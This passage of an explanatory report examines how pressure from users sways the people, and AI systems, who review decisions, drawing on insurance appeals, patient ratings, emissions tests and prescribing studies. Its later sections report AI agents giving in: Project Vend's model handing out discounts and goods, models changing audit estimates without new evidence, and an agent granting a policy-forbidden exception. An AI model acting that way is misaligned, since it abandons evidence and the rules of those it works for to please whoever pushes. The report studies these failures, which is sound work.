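An organisation could separate corrections from concessions by giving new reviewers a mixture of appealed and unappealed files, without showing them who complained. They would read each file twice, first with only what the original decision maker had, then with later documents added. Any denial they disagreed with on the first reading would count as an error. If, on the second reading, they would still refuse a request that the insurer had approved on appeal, the approval was probably a concession.

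Patients who appeal send in more documents, so for the second reading researchers would have to request the missing records for the unappealed files too. Otherwise the appealed requests would look stronger just because their files were more complete, and reviewers could tell from a thick file that the patient had appealed. Two reviewers should read each file independently, since doctors often disagree about what a patient needs.

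The following invented results show what the test could reveal. They cover 1,000 denials, with the last row estimated from a random sample.

| | Denials | Wrong on the original file | Request sound once documents arrive | Refusal right on both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed on appeal | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Upheld on appeal | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Never appealed | 900 | 90 | 45 | 765 |

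Here 140 of the 1,000 denials were wrong from the start, and appeals corrected 50 of them. Another 20 reversals came from new documents, and 10 were concessions. Some people won through persistence when they shouldn't have, but the insurer's much bigger failure was refusing 135 sound requests that nobody appealed.

In a simpler experiment, researchers would offer help with an appeal to a random half of the people whose requests an insurer denies. This would show whether the insurer would reverse many of the decisions that people now accept, but not whether it should, because an insurer that gives way to anyone who appeals would produce the same result as one that makes many mistakes.

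The US health department's inspector general ran something close to the first test in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). Coding experts and doctors reviewed a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases, the insurer had asked for more documents although the file already contained enough.

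That estimate suggests that many wrong denials were never appealed. In 2019, according to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials. Even if every appealed denial was wrong, another 5.5 in every 100 denials were wrong and went unappealed, which is more than two fifths of all the wrong ones. This holds whatever the insurers' reasons for reversing decisions. The figure is rough because the sample was small, covered a single week and came from a different set of records than the appeal rate.

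The same numbers make it doubtful that every reversal corrected a mistake in the original file. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials that year, or about 6 in every 100 denials. If all 6 were wrong, at most 7 wrong denials remained among the 92.5 that nobody appealed, a rate of under 8%. Appealed denials would then have been wrong at least ten times as often as the rest. It seems more likely that new paperwork or concessions explain a fair number of the reversals than that doctors are that good at choosing which denials to fight. The inspectors wanted an overall error rate, not a comparison of the two groups, so their study can't show more precisely how many reversals corrected mistakes.

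A newer US government pilot, WISeR, would allow a more direct test. Since January 2026 it has used AI, alongside human reviewers, to decide on prior authorisation for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states. Researchers would need its files, which may be hard to get. Neely notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is suing the agency that runs the pilot for records of how the AI works.

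### Who appeals and who doesn't

The Medicare figures suggest that the decision to appeal depends only partly on the merits of the case. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, and it would be surprising if CVS Health's denials were twelve times as likely to deserve an appeal. Appealing is probably much easier for patients whose doctor's office has staff to handle the forms. The figures don't include the income, education or health of the people who appeal.

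Property taxes offer better evidence on individuals, although the decisions involved no AI overseers. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, studied homeowners' appeals against tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. Black and Hispanic homeowners appealed less often than others, won less often when they appealed, and typically got smaller reductions when they won. The effort of filing an appeal could explain the first difference, but not easily the other two.

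Brinsa argues that when customer service rewards persistence, getting help depends on having free time. A person trying to get a refund during a lunch break gives up sooner than someone with the whole afternoon. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* makes a broader argument about disadvantaged people, who tend to have fewer trusted guides, know less about how institutions work, and suffer more when something goes wrong. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measures who complains.

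New York's proposal would require companies to count, at least once a year, the automated conversations that they resolved without a human and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. As Brinsa points out, the second count would include people who come back but miss those who give up. Statistics on appeals also leave out people who give up.

Appeals can create unfairness when some groups use them more than others, even if every reversal is right. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 20 requests from each of two equally large groups. The first group appeals 10 of its wrong denials and the second appeals 2. All 12 appeals succeed, which leaves the first group with 10 wrong denials and the second with 18. Abolishing appeals would make the groups equal, but only by leaving all 40 wrong denials in place. A better remedy would be to look for errors among the denials that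 nobody appealed.

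## The case for changing the overseer's incentives or discretion instead

Speed targets give users power over employees, just as ratings do when managers use them. A customer who argues for ten minutes does little harm unless the employer counts calls per hour. Some people conclude that users get most of their power from employers, and that an organisation worried about user pressure should change its targets before it restricts contact. Others would take away the overseer's discretion, so that the overseer can truthfully tell users that no exception is possible.

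Dropping user ratings from an overseer's performance reviews is a form of shielding, since it takes away users' power to punish the overseer. But users can still reach the overseer, argue and complain, so this change avoids most of the objections to keeping users away.

In the refund example, the employee's personal loss from refusing under pressure, s, was 2. Suppose that 1.5 of this came from the employer's use of ratings and 0.5 from the unpleasant argument. If the employer stopped using ratings, s would fall to 0.5 and the approval threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. The employee would then refuse a request with a 0.75 probability of being sound, however angry the customer was.

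### Ratings and antibiotics

In a 2018 study, Kathryn Martinez and colleagues examined patients' ratings of 8,437 online appointments for respiratory infections such as colds. The appointments were with 85 doctors at one national telemedicine provider in the US between January 2013 and August 2016. Viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but 66% of the patients got an antibiotic. That is about twice the appropriate rate, according to a paediatrician quoted in KLCC's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* (2018). Patients rated each appointment out of five stars, and these ratings fed into the doctor's overall score.

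Of the patients who got an antibiotic, 90% gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got another drug and 72% of those who got no prescription. Doctors' antibiotic prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%, and those who prescribed them more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.41. According to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), every doctor in the top quarter for satisfaction prescribed antibiotics in at least half of these appointments.

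If prescribing choices cause the differences in ratings, a doctor who cuts antibiotic prescriptions from 66 to 33 per 100 patients, and gives nothing to the 33 who no longer get them, loses about six five-star ratings. Giving those 33 another drug, such as a cough medicine, reduces the loss to only one or two. Even small losses can matter because, as Martinez and colleagues note, employers usually judge doctors by their percentile (quoted in Advisory Board, *Give me antibiotics—or else*, 2018).

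The study gives good evidence that doctors had an incentive to prescribe, but much weaker evidence that they responded to it. Ratings counted for every doctor, so the researchers had no comparison group without the incentive. They also grouped patients by what they received, not by what they asked for. Doctors may have prescribed antibiotics for other reasons, such as to save time. In a related study of the same appointments, Martinez and colleagues found that those ending in an antibiotic prescription were about 20 seconds shorter. A doctor with a target for appointments per hour would have a second reason to prescribe.

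English family doctors face a similar incentive, because a patient satisfaction survey feeds into their pay. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study of 7,800 practices, 96% of the national total, in which a practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics than average ranked around the 44th or 45th percentile for satisfaction instead of the 50th. This study was also observational, and it compared whole practices rather than individual decisions.

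Doctors may be able to reduce the penalty themselves. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video appointments at a company that trained its clinicians in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal.

| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
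| Patients who got an antibiotic | 66% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |
| Five stars after another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The gap in patient ratings between getting an antibiotic and getting no prescription was 18 percentage points in the first study and about 5 in the second. Training may have helped narrow the gap, but the later study covered a different company and period, and included only colds and uncomplicated bronchitis, for which antibiotics are never appropriate. Its clinicians kept their prescribing rates low even though patients still rated them, so ratings don't make overprescribing inevitable.

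How a company uses patient ratings also matters. In the later study, patients gave one star after 2.4% of appointments without a prescription, compared with 0.1% of those with an antibiotic. Appointments without a prescription made up less than a quarter of all appointments but received two thirds of the one-star ratings. A company that reviews every one-star rating would therefore penalise refusals far more than one that looks at average scores.

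Martinez's team suggested leaving appointments for respiratory infections out of doctors' scores. Patients could still ask for antibiotics and complain if refused, but the complaint would not affect the doctor's score. As far as the studies report, none of these doctors was overseeing an AI system. But an employer could rate a doctor who approves or overrides an AI system's prescriptions the same way, so the incentive probably applies there too, though its size might differ because patients may blame the software for a refusal.

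### Lost business and emissions tests

Users can also punish an employer by going elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), which looks at New York State, where private garages test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. They found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that loses a customer also loses repair work.

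The study covered all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area and for the car's age, mileage and model. Since about 7% of cars failed, each additional competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

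The researchers could not assign competitors to garages at random, and busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways. But three comparisons make competition the most likely explanation:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their results.
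- A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, which also resets several readiness indicators. The test allows two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars, which makes this trick harder. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

This is better evidence about cause than the telemedicine study, although the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. The effect is also small. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which is easier to fake, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition from nearby garages probably explains only part of such cheating.

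Customers did not need to threaten anyone, because the garage could anticipate losing them. Most inspectors had little to gain personally, since garages paid them by the hour and bribes were fairly rare. Inspectors who changed jobs also adopted the pass rate of their new garage. The pressure therefore seems to have reached them through their employer, and hiding the inspector from the car's owner would have done little to stop it.

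No AI was involved, but like overseers, the inspectors stand between the car computer's detection of a fault and the official result.

### Rewarding accuracy

An employer can also give the overseer a reason to resist users by checking some decisions and rewarding accurate ones. In the model, this raises k, the fraction of the losses from wrong decisions that the overseer feels. With s = 2, raising k from one half to one raises the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, and making the losses count double raises it to 0.8. Rewarding accuracy therefore reduces the effect of pressure but doesn't eliminate it. Unlike a penalty on every approval, this reward gives the overseer no reason to refuse sound requests.

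Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules. Those factories could no longer choose their auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

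Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by 80%. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The factories also reduced their pollution.

The reform worked even though the auditors still visited the factories. But the researchers changed everything together, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own. The random assignment and central fee are also forms of shielding, because they took away the factories' power to hire and fire auditors. Accuracy pay also requires someone to find out the right answer afterwards, which an engineer can do by measuring a chimney again the following week, but nobody can do by re-examining a coat that the customer has thrown away.

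### Making the answer fixed

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by being unable to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who claims to have a limit of $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe this, since the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. But suppose the buyer has made a binding bet with someone else and loses $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $18,000 would then cost them $23,000, so they would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet, and would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, has to accept that price.

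A hard stop in software can do the same for an overseer. Doctors can dismiss most clinical alerts with a click, but a hard stop blocks the order altogether. A doctor who can't order the drug can't give in, however unpleasant the patient gets. A patient who understands this also has less reason to argue. As with the bet, the user must know about the rule and believe it. Customers who learn that a supervisor can make exceptions will ask for the supervisor.

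The emissions tests provide some evidence that giving overseers less discretion reduces users' influence on them, since competition hardly affected the cars whose results were harder to manipulate. They also show that people can get round fixed rules by changing the facts that go into them. Some garages plug the testing equipment into a clean car of the same model, and Bennett and colleagues mention that cheats in Atlanta passed 1,400 cars this way in five months. Kambam and colleagues note a milder version among doctors, who can respond to programmes to reduce antibiotic use by changing the diagnosis to one that permits the drug.

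The main drawback of a fixed rule is that it also blocks people who deserve an exception. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that made it almost impossible to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take it. Doctors who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with about 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. The trial tested ordinary software and did not measure pressure from patients, so it is evidence about the drawbacks of hard stops but doesn't show whether they help overseers resist pressure from users.

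Whether a strict rule is better than discretion depends on how often pressure succeeds. Suppose 100 customers ask for late refunds and, as before, a wrongful approval carries a loss of 9 and a wrongful refusal a loss of 1. Ten of the customers have excellent evidence, and their requests have a 0.98 probability of being sound. Refusing one of these requests has an expected loss of 0.98 and granting it 0.18, so a rule against all late refunds adds 0.8 to the expected loss each time, or 8 in total. An employee with discretion would grant all ten, but would also give in to some customers whose requests have only a 0.75 probability of being sound. Granting one of those adds 1.5 compared with refusing it. The rule is therefore better if the employee would give in to six or more of these customers, and discretion is better otherwise. Where a wrongful refusal can kill someone, the rule will usually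 do worse.

Taking away all discretion also defeats the purpose of having an overseer. Schelling's buyer knows what the house is worth, but an organisation appoints an overseer because the AI system might be wrong. An organisation could let overseers block the AI system's approvals but not reverse its refusals, so users would have no concession to win. But wrongful refusals would stand, and those are the mistakes users are best placed to point out.

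### Letting an AI system hold the line

An AI system might combine discretion with firmness, because it could read the customer's evidence and make exceptions but has no salary or promotion to lose. Users might also push it less. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, some studies suggest that people expect a human to be easier to talk out of a decision than an AI system.

But developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, which can work like a satisfaction target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that sycophantic models, which tend to agree with their users, validate people more often than human judges do, and that users prefer and trust these models more. A company that trains on users' approval could therefore end up with a system that gives in to them, even though no customer can affect the system's pay.

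In Anthropic's Project Vend, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some goods away. When one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discounts, then started offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. In a later phase, the company added an AI manager. Discounts fell sharply, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

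The customers worked for Anthropic, some were probably testing the system for fun, and the stakes were low. The first model is also far behind those of late 2026. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, published in November 2026, tested nine newer models: six commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three with open weights.

Each model acted as an assistant to an auditor of a fictional manufacturer and estimated one figure in the accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons, each accounting for $550,000 of the difference, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. The experiment ran six cases like this eight times per model, producing 432 first estimates. The analysis included only the 371 that matched the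 evidence.

Each model then received a message saying its estimate was too high or too low, with no new evidence. The sender was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of the auditor, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A control message just asked the model to confirm or revise its figure. In some versions, the partner also hinted at a promotion for the auditor, or the CFO hinted at a job with the client. Other versions replaced the hint with an irrelevant sentence about a meeting or an office move, to check whether the extra words alone had an effect.

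The CFO's position is the closest to that of a user, because the CFO belongs to the company under audit and would generally benefit from a lower figure. The models lowered their estimate at the CFO's request in only 2 of 371 trials, and neither involved a commercial model. People inside the audit firm had more success:

- When the partner or colleague asked for a lower figure, the commercial models gave way in 10 of 538 trials. Two of the open models usually obeyed the partner, Gemma 4 in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 in 43 of 48.
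- When asked for a higher, more cautious figure, the commercial models gave way to the partner in 25% of trials and to the colleague in 19%, compared with 4% after the control message. With the partner, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.
- The CFO's requests for a higher figure had no significant effect on the commercial models, but Gemma 4 agreed in 35 of 38 trials.

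Across all models, the challengers got their way less often when they hinted at a career benefit (52 of 1,484 trials) than when they used the irrelevant sentence (194 of 1,484). After the CFO's hint of a job, the models escalated the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 after the irrelevant sentence. The models' responses varied more after the partner's hint of promotion. OpenAI's three models escalated in 72% of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

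This is direct evidence about AI systems under pressure, and it suggests current models can resist a client better than Project Vend's shopkeeper resisted its customers. But the pressure was a single mild message, whereas the shop's customers could keep trying. The auditing profession also has explicit rules on unsupported claims and job offers, and the models behaved most alike where those rules were clearest. The paper cites other experiments in which AI agents did worse. In one, a user persuaded a customer-service agent to grant an exception its policy forbade. In another, an agent believed a salesperson over the company's own records in nearly every case.

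The way the models resisted pressure is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to treat users fairly. Most of the commercial models resisted the client more than their own side, and when they gave in, they mostly became more cautious. A refund system that behaved like this would resist pressure from customers but might become stricter whenever a manager complained about costs. And a system that escalates under pressure passes the customer on to a person, who then faces the same threat.

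A company that wants a firm limit would do better to put it in the payment software than in the AI system's instructions. If the software rejects any refund above $50, users can't persuade the AI system to pay $60. Like any hard stop, this also blocks deserved exceptions.

### When better incentives would be enough

Changing incentives could make limits on contact unnecessary where most of the pressure comes from the employer's own targets. This may well be true of the refund desk, where customers rarely meet the same employee twice and an angry message does little lasting harm once managers stop counting it. The shop could test this by leaving ratings out of performance reviews for a random half of its staff. If both halves then approved equally well-supported requests at the same rate whether or not the customer made threats, the shop would have little reason to hide its staff from customers.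 If threats still raised approval rates in both halves, ratings were not the main problem.

Employers can do less where users choose the person who makes the decision. If a telemedicine company stopped basing doctors' pay on ratings, patients would still pick the doctor with 4.9 stars over the one with 4.7, so the company would also have to hide the ratings or assign the doctors. A garage that became stricter on its own would lose customers to its neighbours, so only the state could change the incentives for all garages, as the regulator in Gujarat did for auditors. The regulator adopted random assignment and repeat checks for auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie, a research organisation that supported the trial there.

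Some pressure doesn't depend on an employer. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz Utils without pay, had no targets that anyone could relax, and the messages pressuring him appealed to his sense of duty. A patient who threatens a nurse, or a user who posts a moderator's home address, does harm that no change to a bonus scheme can remove. In these cases the overseer needs protection from the user.

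## Do patients' requests change what clinicians approve?

If patients can sway clinicians, a patient who asks for a drug should get it more often than an identical patient who doesn't. Researchers can't find identical patients, so in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz and colleagues (2005) sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in California and New York State. Each doctor was due to see one actor with the symptoms of major depression and one with those of adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event that is usually milder and often doesn't call for medication. The actor asked for a particular brand of antidepressant in about a third of the visits, asked for medication in general in another third, and made no request in the rest.

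| Doctors who prescribed an antidepressant | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 31% | 10% |
| Request for medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Request for a particular brand | 53% | 55% |

The actors followed scripts and the researchers assigned the visits at random, so the requests very probably caused the increases. But each percentage is based on only about 50 visits, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

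Requests also helped people who needed treatment. Kravitz and colleagues counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor offered an antidepressant, a mental health referral or another appointment within two weeks. Among the actors portraying major depression, 56% of those who made no request received this care, compared with 98% of those who asked for medication. A clinic that kept patients from asking would have protected some people from unnecessary medication but left many depressed patients without any of this care.

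The effect also depended on how patients asked. Per 100 patients with each condition, a general request added 45 prescriptions for major depression and 29 for adjustment disorder. A request for a brand added 22 for major depression and 45 for adjustment disorder. When patients named a brand, more of the extra prescriptions went to those with adjustment disorder, who needed them less.

The actors didn't threaten anyone, so this is only a mild form of user pressure. The doctor also learns from a request that the patient is willing to take the drug, which is a legitimate reason to prescribe it. The experiment shows that requests make doctors more likely to prescribe, but it can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the awkwardness of saying no.

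### Requests that make doctors suspicious

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Do patient medication requests affect primary care physician prescribing?*, showed 192 primary care doctors videos of actors playing patients and asked what they would prescribe. When a patient with symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain that runs down the leg, asked for the opioid oxycodone, 20% of the doctors said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% when the patient asked only for help with the pain. For a patient with knee arthritis, asking for the painkiller Celebrex raised the share of doctors who would prescribe it from 24% to 53%. The patient's race, sex and social class did not affect whether a request succeeded.

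In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017), the patient requesting oxycodone said that a spouse had some tablets left over from dental surgery, and that one had worked amazingly well the night before. A doctor might reasonably give some weight to that information. The request changed the choice of opioid more than the decision to prescribe one. Doctors would have given some narcotic to 66% of the patients who asked for oxycodone and 55% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

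The request also made some doctors suspicious. Of those who heard it, 21% listed "drug-seeking" as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. Auditors also seem to become suspicious when a client pushes too hard. But suspicion did not obviously protect the doctors from giving in, since the suspicious ones were about as willing to prescribe oxycodone (2 of 23) as the rest (18 of 169). In interviews, 52 doctors brought up drug-seeking after hearing the request, but only two of them concluded that it was the most likely explanation. Most of the others thought the patient seemed truthful.

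A large experiment in *Patient expectations do matter* (Wang, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite effect. Each of 1,436 hospital doctors in Tuscany compared two situations and chose the one in which they would be more likely to prescribe antibiotics. A patient's request lowered the odds that doctors chose that situation, with an odds ratio of 0.80. If the two situations were otherwise the same, doctors would pick the one with the request about 44% of the time instead of 50%.

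Hospital doctors may care less about disappointing someone they won't see again. *When do doctors follow patients' orders?* (2014) fits this explanation, since it found that physicians report little influence from patients, and least of all in large workplaces such as hospitals. But both studies rely on what doctors say about themselves. The Tuscan questions were part of a routine staff survey, and doctors who know they should resist demands for antibiotics may have answered accordingly. The antidepressant experiment is the better guide to behaviour, at least in family medicine, because the American doctors in it thought they were treating real patients.

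### What clinicians think patients want

Clinicians can be influenced by what they think a patient wants, even if the patient doesn't ask for it. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013), clinicians in 13 European countries recorded how they treated adults with an acute cough and whether they thought each patient wanted antibiotics. After the appointment, the patients reported whether they had expected, hoped for or asked for antibiotics. Of the 2,690 patients analysed, 54% got a prescription.

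| | Share of patients | Odds ratio for getting antibiotics | Chance of antibiotics if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient expected antibiotics | 45% | 2.08 | 68% |
| Patient hoped for antibiotics | 41% | 2.48 | 71% |
| Patient asked for antibiotics | 10% | 0.61 (not significant) | 38% |
| Clinician thought the patient wanted antibiotics | 31% | 12.18 | 92% |

The last column converts the odds ratios into probabilities, because an odds ratio is easy to misread as the number of times more likely a prescription becomes. A ratio of 12.18 turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of about 12 to 1, which raises the chance of a prescription from 50% to 92%.

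Requests may still affect prescribing, despite the ratio of 0.61 for asking. The researchers seem to have estimated all four ratios together. If so, 0.61 compares patients who asked with patients who didn't when the clinician held the same belief about what they wanted. But asking is an obvious way to make a clinician believe that a patient wants antibiotics. Clinicians thought that 66% of the patients who asked wanted them, compared with 27% of those who didn't ask. The ratio for that belief, 12.18, would therefore include any effect a request had by informing the clinician.

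About a third of the patients who clinicians thought wanted antibiotics had not been hoping for them, and clinicians missed half of those who had. This suggests anticipated pressure, in which clinicians give way to a complaint or disappointed look that they expect but that may never come. *Determinants of appropriate antibiotic and NSAID prescribing in unscheduled outpatient settings* (Ward, Matheny and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mismatch in interviews at the US health service for military veterans. Clinicians described patients who expected to leave with a prescription, but the veterans mostly wanted to get better.

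The patients' wishes were also poor evidence about their illness. Those who expected, hoped for or asked for antibiotics were no sicker than the others and recovered at about the same speed, whether or not they got the drugs. A clinician therefore can't justify prescribing antibiotics for a cough on the grounds that patients who want them will benefit more. The dissatisfaction that clinicians feared was also fairly limited. More than nine in ten patients were satisfied, and only those who had hoped for antibiotics but not received them were less satisfied than the others. Clinicians identified only 15 of the 123 patients who did not report being satisfied.

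These findings leave the cause of the prescriptions uncertain. Clinicians recorded the prescription and what they thought the patient wanted on the same form, so some may have decided to prescribe first and then persuaded themselves that the patient wanted it. Something the form didn't capture, such as how miserable the patient looked, could have led to both the belief and the prescription. Patients reported what they had hoped for after they knew what they had received, which may have affected their answers.

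A later audit has the same weakness but shows how much the pattern varies. *The effect of a GP’s perception of a patient request for antibiotics* (Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,982 appointments for coughs and sore throats in 18 countries. Family doctors perceived a request, spoken or unspoken, in 12% of cases, and the odds ratio for prescribing when they did was 4.35. For a moderately ill 50-year-old, a perceived request raised the predicted chance of antibiotics from 32% to 82% in Belgium and from 39% to 59% in Greece. Only a handful of practices took part in most countries, so these differences may reflect the practices more than the countries. The odds ratio was much higher for flu-like illness (13.86) than for chest infections (2.87). Domen and colleagues suggest that doctors trust their examination findings more when the problem is in the chest.

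### An experiment on the approval threshold

In *Expectations for antibiotics increase their prescribing*, Sirota, Round and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether expectations affect prescribing, using a design that fits the model of approval thresholds unusually well. They asked 305 British family doctors about Sarah, an imaginary 15-year-old swimmer with an ear infection. In one version her season was over, while in the other she had important competitions coming up and her mother wanted something done. The doctors said how willing they were to prescribe antibiotics and how likely it was that bacteria had caused the infection.

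The second version made doctors clearly more willing to prescribe, but it did not significantly change how likely they thought a bacterial infection was, which averaged 40%. In the model's terms, the threshold fell and p did not change. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*, Sirota regarded this as good news because the doctors were not convincing themselves of a diagnosis. It is also good news for oversight, because an overseer who gives in to pressure may still be able to report honestly how strong the case for approval was.

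The competitions make the result harder to interpret, because they may have raised G, the loss from refusing a sound request, as well as the unpleasantness of refusing. A swimmer with a race next week loses more if a treatable infection goes untreated. A second experiment, in which 131 doctors made a yes-or-no decision, gave mixed results. High expectations raised the odds of a prescription for one imaginary patient (odds ratio 2.31), but for the other the odds ratio was 0.75 and too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

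Doctors' own accounts help explain why the threshold moves. In *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, every doctor interviewed had granted such a request at some point, and most said the main reason was fear of damaging the relationship. They usually refused antibiotics and opioids but granted requests for drugs they considered harmless. The model predicts this pattern because L is small when a wrongful approval does little harm, so even slight awkwardness brings the threshold close to zero. Doctors also differ in how they handle the awkwardness. In *General practitioners' accounts of negotiating antibiotic prescribing decisions with patients*, doctors with high prescribing rates spoke more often of prescribing when they sensed that a patient expected antibiotics, while those with low rates spoke more often of explaining their refusal and acknowledging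 the patient's suffering.

Clinicians who give in to pressure from patients might face more of it later. Sievert, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing*, asked 2,448 British adults to imagine that they took antibiotics as a precaution for an ear infection and recovered. Participants rated what had cured them on a scale from 0 (my immune system) to 100 (the antibiotics). The average was 73, or 61 when the doctor in the scenario had told them that most such infections clear up without treatment. People who gave the antibiotics more credit were more likely to expect them for their next illness, but the correlation was only 0.11, so this cycle is probably weak.

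An explanation can reduce patients' demand for a drug before it reaches the clinician. In *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, Theodoropoulou, Lisi and colleagues (2025) gave 769 British adults 16 imaginary appointments each, four of which called for antibiotics. People were much less inclined to say they needed the drugs when the doctor explained whether the illness was viral or bacterial, and slightly less again when the doctor added a blood test result. The experiment didn't test an AI system's assessment, which might reduce demand as the blood test did or might give the patient something new to dispute.

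### Alerts that clinicians override

Evidence from clinical decision support is closer to AI oversight, although most alerts come from fairly simple software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

The records can hardly show how many of these overrides happened because a patient insisted. The reasons that Poly and colleagues list for overriding allergy, interaction and dose alerts include "will monitor", "no reasonable alternatives" and the patient having tolerated the drug before, but not a patient's request. A doctor who gave in to a patient would have to type that under "other", or more likely would pick "will monitor". Some of the listed reasons may still have come from patients. Patients are best placed to say that a drug caused them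 no trouble last time, and when they do, they are giving the doctor information rather than applying pressure.

A high override rate is also weak evidence of pressure, because many alerts deserve to be ignored. Across the studies, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug allergies the lowest figure was 63%, while for drug interactions the figures ranged from 0% to 95%. Suppose doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts, 5 of them only because the patient insisted. If those patients hadn't insisted, the rate would still be 85%, so nobody would suspect a problem from the total. The count also leaves out patients who pressed a doctor to accept the software's recommendation.

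Researchers could learn more by recording the conversation between patient and clinician as well as the clinician's response to the alert. They would need to know what the patient asked for before the alert appeared, and independent reviewers would need to judge whether each override was right. If bad overrides were more common after requests, that would be evidence of pressure, though patients who ask may differ in other ways from patients who don't.

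### Patients who bring a chatbot's answer

Patients can now bring a chatbot's advice to an appointment. If the chatbot recommends a scan and the hospital's software advises against it, the clinician has to weigh both recommendations and the wishes of a patient who has already sided with one of them.

A chatbot's printed answer gives the clinician information, but it also adds pressure if the clinician worries about having to justify a refusal that contradicts it, perhaps later to a complaints department.

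The diagnoses that patients bring from AI systems may be rather good. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The study compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. On these numbers, a clinician who dismissed an AI system's diagnosis just because a patient brought it in would often reject the better answer.

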